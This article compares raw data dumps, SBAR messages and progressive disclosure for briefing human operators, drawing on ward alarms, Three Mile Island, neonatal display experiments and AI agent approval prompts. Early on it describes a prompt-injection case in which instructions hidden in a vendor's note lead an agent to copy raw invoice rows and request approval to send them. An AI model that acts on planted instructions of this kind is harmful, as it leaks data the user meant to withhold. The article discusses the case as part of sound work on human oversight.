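# How to present context to human operators: raw data dumps, SBAR handover and progressive disclosure

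## What does an operator receive from an automated system, and how can formats be compared?

When an automated system needs a person, called the operator, to decide or act, its interface has to present the context, meaning the facts about the situation and its history that the operator needs for the decision. Hospitals, refineries and airlines have worked on this problem for decades. It now also faces companies that run AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools such as a browser or an email client. A designer can pass on everything the system recorded, send a short message in fixed parts, or show an overview and provide the detail on request.

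### When a system turns to a person

Alarms are the most familiar signals that operators receive from automated systems. According to *Alarm Management*, by the consultancy exida, the industrial standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 define an alarm as an audible or visible signal to the operator about a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A limit that only triggers a log entry is not an alarm by this definition, and neither is a message meant for a maintenance technician.

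Approval requests work differently, because the system has already chosen an action and waits for a yes or a no. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, then ask permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. Only the file's history reveals the problem, and a prompt that shows just the next step omits it.

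Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. Most prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the 97% approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless.

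A system may also escalate a case that it cannot settle. In Claude Code, the automated check hands decisions back to the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In other cases, the operator has to check completed work. *HANSEL* (2026) describes an interface that highlights the evidence for a web agent's answer on the web pages themselves. At a change of shift, or handover, the operator takes on responsibility for a task along with the information, often from someone who is about to leave.

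Readers have very different amounts of time and freedom on these occasions. A nurse answering an alarm may have a minute and no list of options, while someone checking a finished report can spend an afternoon on it.

### Three formats

A raw dump contains all recorded data or events, usually in time order, without selection or interpretation. For an AI agent, it is the full trace, which records each step, including every tool call, the results and the agent's commentary. Even a raw dump reflects earlier choices, since an engineer decided which sensors to record and how often.

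SBAR is a message in four fixed parts, Situation, Background, Assessment and Recommendation, which hospital staff use to report on patients. NHS England's *SBAR Implementation and Training Guide* (2017) recommends it for escalating urgent problems and for handing patients over between teams. *Tool: SBAR*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes what goes in each part. Situation covers who is calling, about whom, and what is happening now. Background gives the relevant history, symptoms and test results. Assessment is what the sender thinks the problem is, and Recommendation is what the sender wants done and by when.

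Progressive disclosure, a pattern from 1980s office software, shows a short overview first and more detail only when the reader asks for it. In *Progressive Disclosure*, the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen applies it to AI agents by putting the outcome and any decision awaiting approval on the first screen, with the step-by-step trace behind it.

### One alarm, shown three ways

In the following invented case, a hospital ward monitor tracks Mr Lind, aged 68, in bed 14, on his first night after a hip replacement. At 02:50 it alerts the night nurse. All three displays show his name, age, bed and operation at the top.

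As a raw dump, the nurse sees this log:

| Time | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 22:00 | Usual blood-pressure tablet given |
| 02:00 | Blood pressure 124/76, heart rate 78 |
| 02:10 | Blood pressure 121/74, heart rate 80 |
| 02:20 | Blood pressure 118/72, heart rate 82 |
| 02:21 | Oxygen saturation 96% |
| 02:30 | Blood pressure 116/70, heart rate 84 |
| 02:37 | Blood-pressure sensor: no signal for 50 seconds |
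| 02:40 | Blood pressure 94/56, heart rate 97 |
| 02:45 | Blood pressure 91/54, heart rate 101 |
| 02:46 | Oxygen saturation 95% |
| 02:50 | Blood pressure 88/52, heart rate 105 |
| 02:50 | Alarm: upper blood pressure below 90 |

As an SBAR message, which software in the monitor has composed:

> Situation: Mr Lind's blood pressure has fallen to 88/52 and his heart rate is 105.
>
> Background: This is his first night after a hip replacement. He had his usual blood-pressure tablet at 22:00. At 02:00 his blood pressure was 124/76 and his heart rate was 78.
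>
> Assessment: He may be losing blood.
>
> Recommendation: See him now and call the doctor on duty.

With progressive disclosure, the nurse first sees two lines and a control:

> Blood pressure 88/52, down from 116/70 at 02:30.
>
> Heart rate 105, up from 84.
>
> Open: readings and sensor events since 02:00

Tapping the control opens the second layer, which shows a chart of both readings and, below it, the entry about the sensor that lost its signal at 02:37. Another tap opens the third layer, the complete log.

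The sensor entry matters because the first low reading comes straight after it. The pressure had been drifting down by a few points every ten minutes, then dropped by 22 across the gap. Perhaps the sensor slipped when Mr Lind turned over and has read too low ever since. But the rising heart rate suggests a real fall in pressure, although pain can also raise the heart rate. A nurse who knows about the gap would probably take the pressure again by hand while looking for signs of bleeding, whereas one with only the SBAR message has no reason to suspect the sensor and will tend to picture a steady decline over fifty minutes.

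The example does not show that SBAR is the worst of the three formats, because the software could have put the gap in the Background part and still sent a regular SBAR message. Similarly, in the model message from the US Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2017), a nurse reports a patient with a blood pressure of 90/50, suspects a bleed, and adds in the Assessment that two relevant test results are not available.

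### Four variables that formats mix together

The three displays differ in four ways at once:

| | Log | SBAR message | Layered view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which facts it includes | All twelve entries | Three entries, plus an inference and a request | All twelve entries, across the layers |
| Arrangement | By time | By four fixed headings | By urgency, then by time |
| Visibility | Everything at once | Everything at once | Two readings at once, the rest on request |
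| Author | Sensors and the medication record | Software that interprets the readings | Software that selects readings without interpreting them |

If night nurses did better with one of these displays than with another, nobody could tell which of the four differences had helped them, so an experimenter has to change one at a time. Adding the sensor gap to the SBAR message changes the selection of facts but not their arrangement. Sorting the log by sensor changes only the arrangement. Starting the layered view with its second layer already open changes visibility. Having a colleague instead of the software write the SBAR message changes the author, provided the wording stays the same.

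*HANSEL* is a real example of some of these choices. To select what the reader sees, it instructs a language model to leave out the plans that the web agent abandoned and keep the path that led to the answer. The reader can then view the remaining pages of evidence side by side in a grid or one after another in a carousel, which changes what is visible at once but not the evidence itself.

An evidence-matched comparison is an experiment in which two displays contain the same facts and differ only in arrangement. Hossain and colleagues included one in their study of approval prompts. They started with a conventional prompt, added the exact details of the pending action, and then added the user's original instruction and a full log in time order. The fourth version contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and combined them into one statement of what the action would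 do. A difference in results between the conventional prompt and the log mostly reflects the extra information, while a difference between the log and the fourth version reflects how the facts are arranged. The researchers also kept any verdict of "violation" off the screen, because it would have been an additional fact.

The source of an account also affects whether it is correct. A measurement such as "Blood pressure 88/52" can be wrong if a sensor is faulty, but an inference such as "He may be losing blood" could be wrong even if every sensor worked and the message listed all twelve entries. For AI agents, the risk is greater when the agent that made a mistake also writes the summary of its own work. Hossain and colleagues avoided this by drawing their statements from a separate recorder of the agent's tool calls, which doesn't use the agent's reports about itself. This reduces the risk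 but doesn't remove it, because a recorder can miss an event.

### What the operator understands

A display may contain every relevant fact and still leave the operator with a wrong picture of the situation. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studied pilots, gave the standard account of this in her 1995 paper *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, which divides situation awareness into three levels. Level 1 is perception of the relevant facts, level 2 is comprehension of what they mean together, and level 3 is projection of what will happen next.

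On the ward, perception means that the nurse notices the low pressure, the fast heart rate and the gap in the signal. Comprehension means seeing that these fit either a bleed or a slipped sensor, though a slipped sensor explains the fast heart rate less well. Projection means expecting a bleeding patient to get worse within minutes if nobody acts. Endsley kept all three separate from the decision. A nurse can understand the situation and still choose badly, or misread it and do the right thing by luck.

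The log contains all the material for level 1, but the nurse must find the one odd entry among the routine ones and work out the rest. The Assessment in the SBAR message provides a ready-made level 2. This saves the nurse work at three in the morning, but the message leaves out a fact that might have changed the conclusion, and nothing in it shows that the fact is missing. In the layered view, level 1 is incomplete until the nurse opens the second layer, so the result depends on whether the nurse does so.

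### What experiments measure

Researchers test *comprehension* by asking questions about the situation, such as when the pressure began to drop sharply, and counting correct answers. In checking tasks, they also count *errors found*, usually faults they planted and can therefore score.

Two further counts, *wrong outputs accepted* and *correct outputs rejected*, measure what people do with a system's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls these errors overreliance and under-reliance on AI advice. A nurse who treats Mr Lind for bleeding when the sensor has slipped makes the first mistake, and one who blames the sensor while he bleeds makes the second, which is much more dangerous here. Telling the nurse about the gap could reduce the first mistake but increase the second, even though the information is true. Most research on these mistakes has studied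 people without special training. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

*Time* is usually the median number of seconds per decision. Many experimenters measure *workload* with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It records how hard the task felt, which may differ from how hard people worked.

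*Calibration* is how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. Experimenters often report the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A nurse who is 90% sure scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if she is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if she is wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always states 50% confidence gets 0.25. The score also improves when people get more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Hossain and colleagues use it to measure calibration, while *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) uses it to measure accuracy.

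Any of these measures can mislead when read alone, and the number of wrong outputs accepted is the easiest to misread. In an invented example, three groups each review 20 requests from an AI agent, 10 harmful and 10 harmless, and each group uses a different display.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests rejected | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
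| B | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

Display C scores perfectly on the number of harmful requests approved because its users rejected everything, which meant the agent got no work done. They might have found the screen so alarming or confusing that refusal seemed the only safe answer. Hossain and colleagues therefore report the approval rate for harmless requests alongside the rate for harmful ones, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise treats appropriate reliance as requiring people both to accept what they should and to reject what they should. In the controlled comparison in Anthropic's post, 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command that the experimenters had slipped in, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. The post does not report how many harmless commands the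 testers or the check refused in that study.

Display B is a subtler case. Its users let through fewer harmful requests than the users of A, but they made just as many mistakes overall. Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people who supervise AI, separates two things that could be going on. Sensitivity is the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion is how much evidence a person demands before calling a request harmful. If H is the share of harmful requests rejected, F the share of harmless requests rejected, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

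sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For display A, H is 0.7 and F is 0.1, so d′ is about 1.81 and c about 0.38. For display B, H is 0.9 and F is 0.3, which gives the same d′ but a c of about −0.38. Users of B are more inclined to reject requests than users of A, but no better at telling them apart.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how common harmful requests are and how serious each kind of mistake is. If only 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful and people respond to each kind of request at the same rates as before, display B stops two more harmful requests than A but also blocks 198 more harmless ones. Overall accuracy doesn't help here either, because a person who approved every request would be right 99% of the time.

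Benk and Miller observed a shift of this kind in an experiment with 290 people, who looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no AI help, some received a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence and the uncertainty without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said the theme was present. Those who only explored the evidence needed about as much as people without help. Word puzzles are very different from hospital work, and the groups saw different content as well as different layouts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of arrangement. It does show that an interface can change which mistakes people make while their overall accuracy stays about the same.

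## What happens when operators receive all the data unsorted?

An operator who receives a raw data dump has to select and interpret the facts alone, often while the situation is still changing. The crew at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, faced this problem on 28 March 1979. They misread the state of the plant, and the reactor core suffered severe damage.

### More than 100 alarms and a hidden leak

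The accident began as a minor equipment fault. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, pressure in the cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the official inquiry, the leak continued for over two hours while the operators did not know the valve was open.

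More than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones or pick out the important ones. A printer listed the alarms, but it fell more than two hours behind events, and at one point it jammed and part of the record was lost. Several instruments went off their scales, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Craig Faust, one of the operators on duty, later told the inquiry that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave him no useful information.

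The operators were closely watching the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit that holds water with steam above it. The steam keeps the whole circuit under high pressure, which stops the water in the reactor from boiling. The operators had been trained to hold the water in this tank at a set level and to avoid "going solid", or letting the tank fill completely. Normally, a high level in the tank means that the circuit has enough water. But when a valve at the top is stuck open, steam escapes, the pressure drops and water elsewhere in the circuit begins to boil. Steam pockets then push water up into the tank, so its level rises even though the circuit as a whole is losing water.

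The operators saw the high level and worried that there was too much water. An emergency system had come on automatically and was pumping in 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100, and much of the core lay uncovered for long periods. The commission concluded that if the operators had not reduced the flow, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

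The control panel's light for the relief valve was itself misleading, because it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators took the light as proof that the valve was closed and did not heed other indications that it was open. Rearranging the panel would not have fixed this, because the fault lay in what the light measured.

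For the same reason, the accident is weak evidence about display formats alone. The commission also blamed poor training, inadequate emergency procedures and a regulator that had concentrated on large leaks. The same pattern had already occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants how operators should respond. A crew that knew this pattern might have recognised it even on a bad panel. The accident does show that trained people can have the evidence for a leak in front of them for two hours without recognising the leak.

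### How many alarms can one operator handle?

Engineers call such a burst of alarms an alarm flood. It usually starts with a single failure, because each change in a plant causes others. When a pump stops, the flow behind it drops, a temperature rises, a second system starts up to compensate, and each of these changes crosses a limit and sets off its own alarm. Most of the alarms in a flood are true. They overwhelm the operator because so many report consequences of one event, and the list doesn't show which event started the chain.

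The industrial standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 define an alarm flood as more than 10 alarms in ten minutes for one operator. They also recommend target alarm rates for normal running. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial companies, adds a scale for alarm rates in the minutes after something has gone badly wrong.

| What to count, for one operator | Recommended level | Where it comes from |
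| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 is very likely acceptable, about 2 is the most that a person can manage | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 |
| Share of time in a flood | Less than 1% | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 |
| Alarms that stay on for a day or longer | Fewer than 5 | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 |
| Alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset | Under 10 should be manageable, 20 to 100 is hard to cope with, over 100 is excessive | EEMUA 191 |

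The averages make sense because the operator has to read each alarm, work out the cause, act, and check that the action worked. One alarm every ten minutes leaves time for all of this, but 100 alarms in ten minutes would leave six seconds for each, even if the operator did nothing else.

An average can also hide the dangerous periods. A plant that averages one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, might be silent for 23 hours and have all 144 in the remaining one. The standards therefore set a separate target for floods. The 1% target still allows about an hour and forty minutes of flooding each week, and floods tend to come when something has failed and the operator most needs a clear display.

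The accident at Three Mile Island predates these recommendations, but they help to show how poor the plant's alarm system was. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. Operators who work under 52 lit alarms learn that a lit alarm is normal, and they have to spot any new one among the old. Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms at the design stage but had not resolved it. After an incident in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility took no corrective action.

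To reduce alarm floods, plant engineers now delete alarms that need no response, suppress those that always follow a planned shutdown, and give the rest fixed priorities. These measures would have reduced the number of alarms at Three Mile Island. It is much less clear that they would have revealed the leak, because no single alarm indicated it. The operators needed to connect a rising water level with a falling pressure, and ranking each separately would not have shown them what the combination meant.

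### Why filtering alone does not solve the problem

*Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 2002) examines why each new wave of technology has made data overload worse instead of solving it. It considers three descriptions of the problem, which lead to different remedies. If overload is clutter, designers should put less on the screen. If it is too much work for the time available, a machine should do some of the sorting. The paper argues that both descriptions miss the third and hardest part of the problem, which is finding what is significant when nobody knows in advance what will be.

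According to their analysis, what a datum means depends on its relation to other data, what the reader is trying to do, and what the reader expected. For example, an operator who sees the pressurizer level rising also needs to know the pressure to interpret it. Rising pressure suggests that the circuit is taking in too much water, whereas falling pressure suggests that steam is escaping from the top.

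A filter can fail because it judges each item by a rule that somebody wrote before the situation arose. In the case of Mr Lind, the ward patient whose blood pressure fell in the night, the log recorded that a sensor lost its signal for 50 seconds. Sensors on sleeping patients often lose contact briefly, so a sensible designer might filter out every gap shorter than a minute. This would usually spare the nurse a useless line, but on the night when the pressure reading dropped by 22 points across the gap, it would have removed the only entry that cast doubt on the reading.

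A more elaborate rule could keep the gap whenever a large change follows it. Such rules are useful, and after Davis-Besse someone could have written one for a rising level with a falling pressure. But they only cover combinations that someone has thought of. Even if a filter reduces 100 alarms to 20, the operator still has to work out how the 20 are related. Sometimes the important sign is a missing message, as when a pump should have started and nothing reports that it did, and a filter can't select a message that doesn't exist.

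Woods and colleagues therefore argued that any solution must respect the principle that "organisation precedes selectivity". People cope with rich scenes because they group what they see into objects and events before deciding what deserves attention. A driver sees a cyclist swerving without having to search thousands of patches of colour for the relevant ones. On this view, a display should first arrange related data into patterns so that readers can then pick out what matters. They recommended that designers place data in a space that shows the relationships, events and contrasts that are informative in a particular line of work.

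The control room displays at Three Mile Island could have shown a relationship as a graph of coolant pressure against temperature, with a line marking where water boils. The operators could then have seen the plant drift towards that line, whatever they believed about the valve. The displays could have shown an event as one entry recording that the valve opened and that pressure fell steadily after the valve should have closed. They could have shown a contrast by drawing the usual course of a shutdown behind the actual one, so that operators could see the two curves diverge.

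Designers still have to choose which relationships to display, and that takes foresight too. The argument for displaying them is that relationships are more stable than events. Water boils at a given pressure and temperature regardless of why the pressure fell, so a display of that relationship can help with faults that nobody predicted. This seems right for a power plant, where physics determines much of what can happen, but it is harder to apply where the important relationships are about people's intentions or are specific to one case. The analysis is also an argument supported by examples, so it does not show how many more errors operators would catch with an organised display. Measuring that requires giving people the same situations in different formats and counting the errors they catch.

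### Graphs or written summaries in intensive care

Some of the few controlled comparisons come from neonatal intensive care, which treats premature or very ill newborns. Monitors record each baby's heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, and oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, which can add up to more than a megabyte of data per patient per day. The usual display is trend graphs, with one line for each measure. These graphs are less raw than a log because they sort the readings by sensor and show changes as shapes. But they contain every reading, including false ones from when a probe falls off, and the reader has to do all the interpretation.

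Installing such displays has not reliably helped patients. A clinical trial of trend monitoring in neonatal intensive care found no improvement in outcomes. Another study found that junior staff, who give most of the immediate care, spend only about 5% of their time looking at the trend displays.

*When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008) built on an experiment that Law and colleagues published in 2005. In that experiment, 40 neonatal doctors and nurses with different levels of experience looked at data from real patients and chose suitable actions from a list of 18, including doing nothing. They saw half of the cases as trend graphs and half as summaries that two experts had written to describe the readings and events without medical interpretation.

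The staff chose more of the appropriate actions when they read text than when they read graphs, and they were just as fast. Yet most said they preferred the graphs, perhaps because they used graphs every day at work. A hospital that chose a display only by asking its staff could therefore have bought the one that helped them less.

The second experiment added text written by a computer. Its 35 participants worked at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh and included all the junior and senior doctors on the neonatal unit. Juniors had at most a year of experience in the specialty and seniors at least eight. Twelve of the seniors had taken part in the first experiment about three years earlier, but all the cases were new.

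The researchers used 24 cases, each covering about 45 minutes of a former patient's data. They chose 21 because staff had then taken one of seven actions, such as adjusting the oxygen, clearing the airway by suction or checking the monitoring equipment. The other three had required no action. Each participant saw eight cases as graphs, eight as human-written text and eight as computer-written text, in separate sessions, and the researchers varied which cases appeared in which format. A side panel gave the same background on the baby in all three formats. Participants had three minutes for each case and ran out of time in only 10 of 840 trials.

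The score rewarded right choices and penalised harmful ones:

score = (appropriate actions chosen ÷ all appropriate actions) − (inappropriate actions chosen ÷ all inappropriate actions)

Suppose two of the listed actions are appropriate for a case and 13 are inappropriate. Someone who picks one appropriate action and two inappropriate ones scores 1/2 − 2/13, or about 0.35. A perfect answer scores 1. Unnecessary but harmless actions do not affect the score.

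| Staff | Graphs | Human-written text | Computer-written text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior nurses | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Junior doctors | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Everyone | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Human-written text did best overall, and its advantage over graphs was statistically significant when van der Meulen and colleagues compared just those two formats. In the comparison of all three formats, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The advantage was 0.06 points, about half the typical spread between participants, so it is noticeable but not dramatic. As in the first experiment, the format made no clear difference to speed. Participants took between 73 and 79 seconds on average to choose their first appropriate action.

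Junior nurses seemed to gain the most from human-written text, but the differences between the staff groups were too small, and the groups too variable, to establish this. The pattern would fit the idea that experienced staff recognise false readings quickly, while beginners have to hold the lines in memory and puzzle over each one.

There is some reason for caution about this result, because the three clinicians who wrote the summaries also decided, before the test, which actions counted as appropriate. They tried to avoid clinical interpretation, and a computer scientist checked their drafts for it. Even so, people who have a view about the right treatment may mention the facts that point to it more prominently. The advantage of text might then come partly from experts subtly directing the reader's attention, which would still be useful on a ward but would not show that text itself works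 better than graphs.

The text also contained fewer facts than the graphs. Its writers left out false readings, such as a value that fell to zero because a probe had come off, and mentioned only clear changes. The graphs included the readings they left out. The researchers matched the other events by marking on the graphs only those mentioned in the human-written text. Because the readings still differed, the comparison cannot separate the benefit to staff of reading sentences from the benefit of having someone else remove the noise.

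The result also depends on the score. People who read human-written text again found a larger share of the appropriate actions, but the share of chosen actions that were appropriate did not differ significantly between the formats. Text apparently helped people to think of more of the right things to do. That is valuable for a baby who needs three interventions, but the experiment is less encouraging if unnecessary interventions are the main worry.

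The results also don't show that words are generally better than graphs. In another experiment, twelve physicians assessed laboratory results from four children in intensive care, using either a conventional table or a display of tiny line graphs. They were significantly faster with the graphs. Readers have to work out each trend from a table of numbers, whereas they can see it directly in a small graph. In the neonatal experiments, readers could already see the trends in the graphs, but they still had to relate several trends to each other and decide which movements were real.

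### When a computer writes the text

Several experts spent a good deal of time on each human-written summary, so no ward could produce them through the night. The computer-written summaries came from BT-45, a prototype program that the researchers' wider project had developed for this purpose.

BT-45 read monitor signals and the record of events, searched for false readings, patterns and trends, and inferred how events were related. It then turned the results into sentences using a structured list of neonatal care concepts. Staff scored 0.34 with its summaries, 0.33 with graphs and 0.39 with human-written text. The difference between the two kinds of text was statistically significant, but the difference between computer-written text and graphs was not.

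Van der Meulen and colleagues described the program's output as at least as good as the graphs. That is a little generous, since finding no difference among 35 people does not rule one out in either direction. The result is still respectable, because the staff had years of practice with graphs and none with BT-45.

A separate analysis of the texts suggests why the program did worse than the experts. The human-written summaries had a more coherent narrative, more often grouped related measures, and tended to be longer. Nobody had told the participants that a computer had written some of the texts, and none of them seemed to suspect it, but several said that certain descriptions were awkward or inconsistent. The difference in grouping is relevant to the argument that organisation has to come before selection. BT-45 had also selected facts and removed noise, yet its readers did no better than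 people who saw all the lines. Perhaps selection is of little use without good organisation. The experiment can't settle this, because the texts also differed in length, wording and content.

The program dates from before 2010 and generated its sentences from knowledge that its developers had built in, unlike a current language model. A current model would almost certainly write a smoother account and could group the measures as a clinician would, which would fix the most visible weaknesses of BT-45. But it could also state things that have no basis in the readings, and fluent prose makes such errors harder to notice. The score of 0.34 is therefore a poor guide to how staff would do with a modern system. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a current model to find out, and the same 24 cases would be a reasonable starting point.

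### Words and graphics in two phone apps

In a more recent online experiment, *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025) compared text and graphics to find the best way of showing where an app's output comes from. The 293 participants were ordinary users with an average age of 24, and 87% were students.

Each participant imagined using two apps. In one scenario, they were looking after a friend's lemon tree, which could not tolerate 0 °C or below, and checked a weather app to decide whether to leave it on the balcony overnight. In the other, an app recommended getting up half an hour earlier, based on data from a sleep-tracking ring. One group of 62 saw the apps' screens with no explanation. A second group of 119 also read a short text about how many degrees the real temperature might differ from the forecast, or which kinds of sleep data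 the recommendation used. The remaining 112 saw graphics instead of the text, with a band of possible temperatures around the forecast, or a graph for each kind of sleep data with symbols to explain the recommendation.

To test comprehension, the researchers asked participants to pick the best of four descriptions of how each app worked. People who had read text did better than those who had received no explanation. They also did better than those who had seen graphics, by 0.13 on a measure that averaged 0.72 across all participants. The graphics group did not do significantly better than the group with no explanation.

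The text group also rated their own understanding of the apps higher than the graphics group did, and they were more satisfied with the explanation, by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale. Hein and colleagues had predicted that the graphics group would be more satisfied. Unlike the neonatal staff in the first experiment, these users liked the format that served them better. But the correlation between how well people thought they understood an app and how well they actually did was only 0.13, so designers can learn very little about users' understanding by asking them whether an explanation is clear.

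Text had a larger advantage in felt understanding and satisfaction for the weather app than for the sleep app. One likely reason is that a band of uncertainty is harder to read than a graph with a smiling face on it. If so, the result partly reflects those particular graphics, and a simpler picture might have done as well as the text. The researchers warned against concluding that text is superior in general.

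The experiment is only indirect evidence about operators. Its participants looked at still pictures, nothing depended on their answers, and the researchers measured whether they understood the app, not whether they made the right decision about the tree. The graphics were also tidy explanations, not raw data dumps. The results do agree with those of the neonatal experiments on one narrow point: a graphic may contain the relevant information without conveying it, and a sentence or two can do better.

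### What the full record preserves

Operators still need access to the raw data, because without it they cannot check the choices behind a summary. In the neonatal experiment, for example, the clinicians left false readings out of their summaries because these would only have distracted the reader. But one of the seven actions the cases were based on was to check the monitoring equipment, and a run of false readings is often the best reason to do that. The published results do not separate the scores by action, so text could have made people worse at those cases even while improving the average.

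A reader with the full data can also disagree with the person or program that interpreted it. A value that drops to zero usually means a loose probe, but a nurse who can see the graph can check how suddenly it fell, whether other measures changed at the same time, and whether it recovered.

The other advantage is that a raw record keeps facts that nobody considered important at the time. The manufacturer installed a special recorder temporarily during the start-up of the Three Mile Island plant and never removed it, although the regulator did not require plants to have one. According to the President's Commission, this recorder preserved a large amount of information that was useful for analysing the accident. Much of that information might not have been recorded if someone had decided beforehand which readings an investigation would need.

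Raw data have limits even in this role. The relief-valve light, one of the plant's basic indicators, misled the crew because it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. Some instruments had reached the end of their scales and could not show how extreme conditions had become. When the alarm printer jammed, information was lost. Even a complete log of what a reactor or an AI agent recorded can therefore omit or misrepresent what happened.

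The investigators who benefited from the recorder could also spend months on the data, and they knew to look for readings that explained a leak. The operators had minutes, did not know what kind of fault they were dealing with, and had to keep the plant under control while they read. Giving them all the data meant giving them more than 100 alarms with nothing to connect them.

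## How does SBAR work, and can a machine send one?

SBAR requires the sender to do the work that a raw data dump leaves to the operator. A nurse who phones a doctor with an SBAR message has already picked out the relevant facts, decided what they probably mean and worked out what she wants from the doctor. The format began as a way to fix bad phone calls between nurses and doctors, and some of its benefits depend on having a person at each end.

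### From a submarine to a maternity ward

Teaching materials often trace SBAR to the US Navy. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *ISBAR revisited* (2020) traces it to nuclear submarines. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (2017) credits Michael Leonard, Doug Bonacum and Suzanne Graham of Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, with adapting it from the Navy.

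*The human factor*, an early paper by Leonard, Graham and Bonacum (2004), presents SBAR as part of a safety programme inspired mainly by airline crew training. It does not mention submarines, and it mentions the military only as one of several fields where briefings are standard.

The submarine story comes from Bonacum's account in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Profiles in Improvement* (2008). He had served in submarines for eight years and later joined Kaiser. In 2002 he sat in on a training session for maternity staff. The nurses complained that doctors ignored their recommendations at night, and the doctors complained that the nurses rambled and never made clear what they wanted. Bonacum remembered the technique junior sailors had used to pass urgent information to their superiors, which he "later labeled as SBAR". He could not recall exactly when the acronym emerged.

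By this account, the habit came from submarines, while the name and the training came from a hospital. The evidence is one man's memory, more than fifteen years after he left the service. It plausibly explains where he got the idea, but it does not show that the Navy had a formal tool called SBAR or had ever tested one.

The format spread quickly. Leonard introduced it to OSF St. Joseph Medical Center in Illinois in autumn 2002. In *SBAR*, Haig, Sutton and Whittington (2006) describe how the hospital promoted it with pocket cards, stickers on the phones and a bonus for the chief nurse that was partly tied to the project's success. Each month a safety officer also phoned ten randomly chosen staff and asked them what the letters stood for and for an example from their daily work. In August 2004 staff answered correctly 60% of the time. The hospital later reported 96% "use" of SBAR over a financial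 year. That figure appears to come from the same phone survey, in which case it measures whether staff could explain SBAR rather than how often they used it in real calls.

### What goes in each part

The Situation is the reason for the call. In an example from Leonard and colleagues, a nurse phones Dr Preston and opens by saying that Mr Lakewood is having trouble breathing. If she began with the patient's age and lung disease, the doctor would not know whether she was calling about an emergency, a prescription or a discharge form, so he could not tell which parts of the history mattered. Starting with the reason also means he has heard the most important sentence if something interrupts the call.

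A case at St. Joseph shows what can happen when nobody states the problem. An elderly patient was taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The laboratory phoned a nurse to report that the patient's blood was clotting too slowly, but she was busy with someone else and did not write the result down. Later she asked the doctor whether he had seen the result. He said yes, but he was looking at a laboratory summary that did not include the latest test. He raised the dose, which made the problem dangerously worse. If the nurse had opened with "the clotting test is too high", they would probably have noticed the misunderstanding. SBAR could not, however, have recovered the number she had not written down.

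In the Background, the nurse explains that Mr Lakewood is 54, has chronic lung disease and had been declining before he suddenly got worse. Without this, the doctor might treat the breathing trouble as new. But according to Leonard and colleagues, nurses learn to describe the whole picture while doctors learn to give headlines, so a long Background can lead to the kind of rambling call that SBAR was supposed to prevent.

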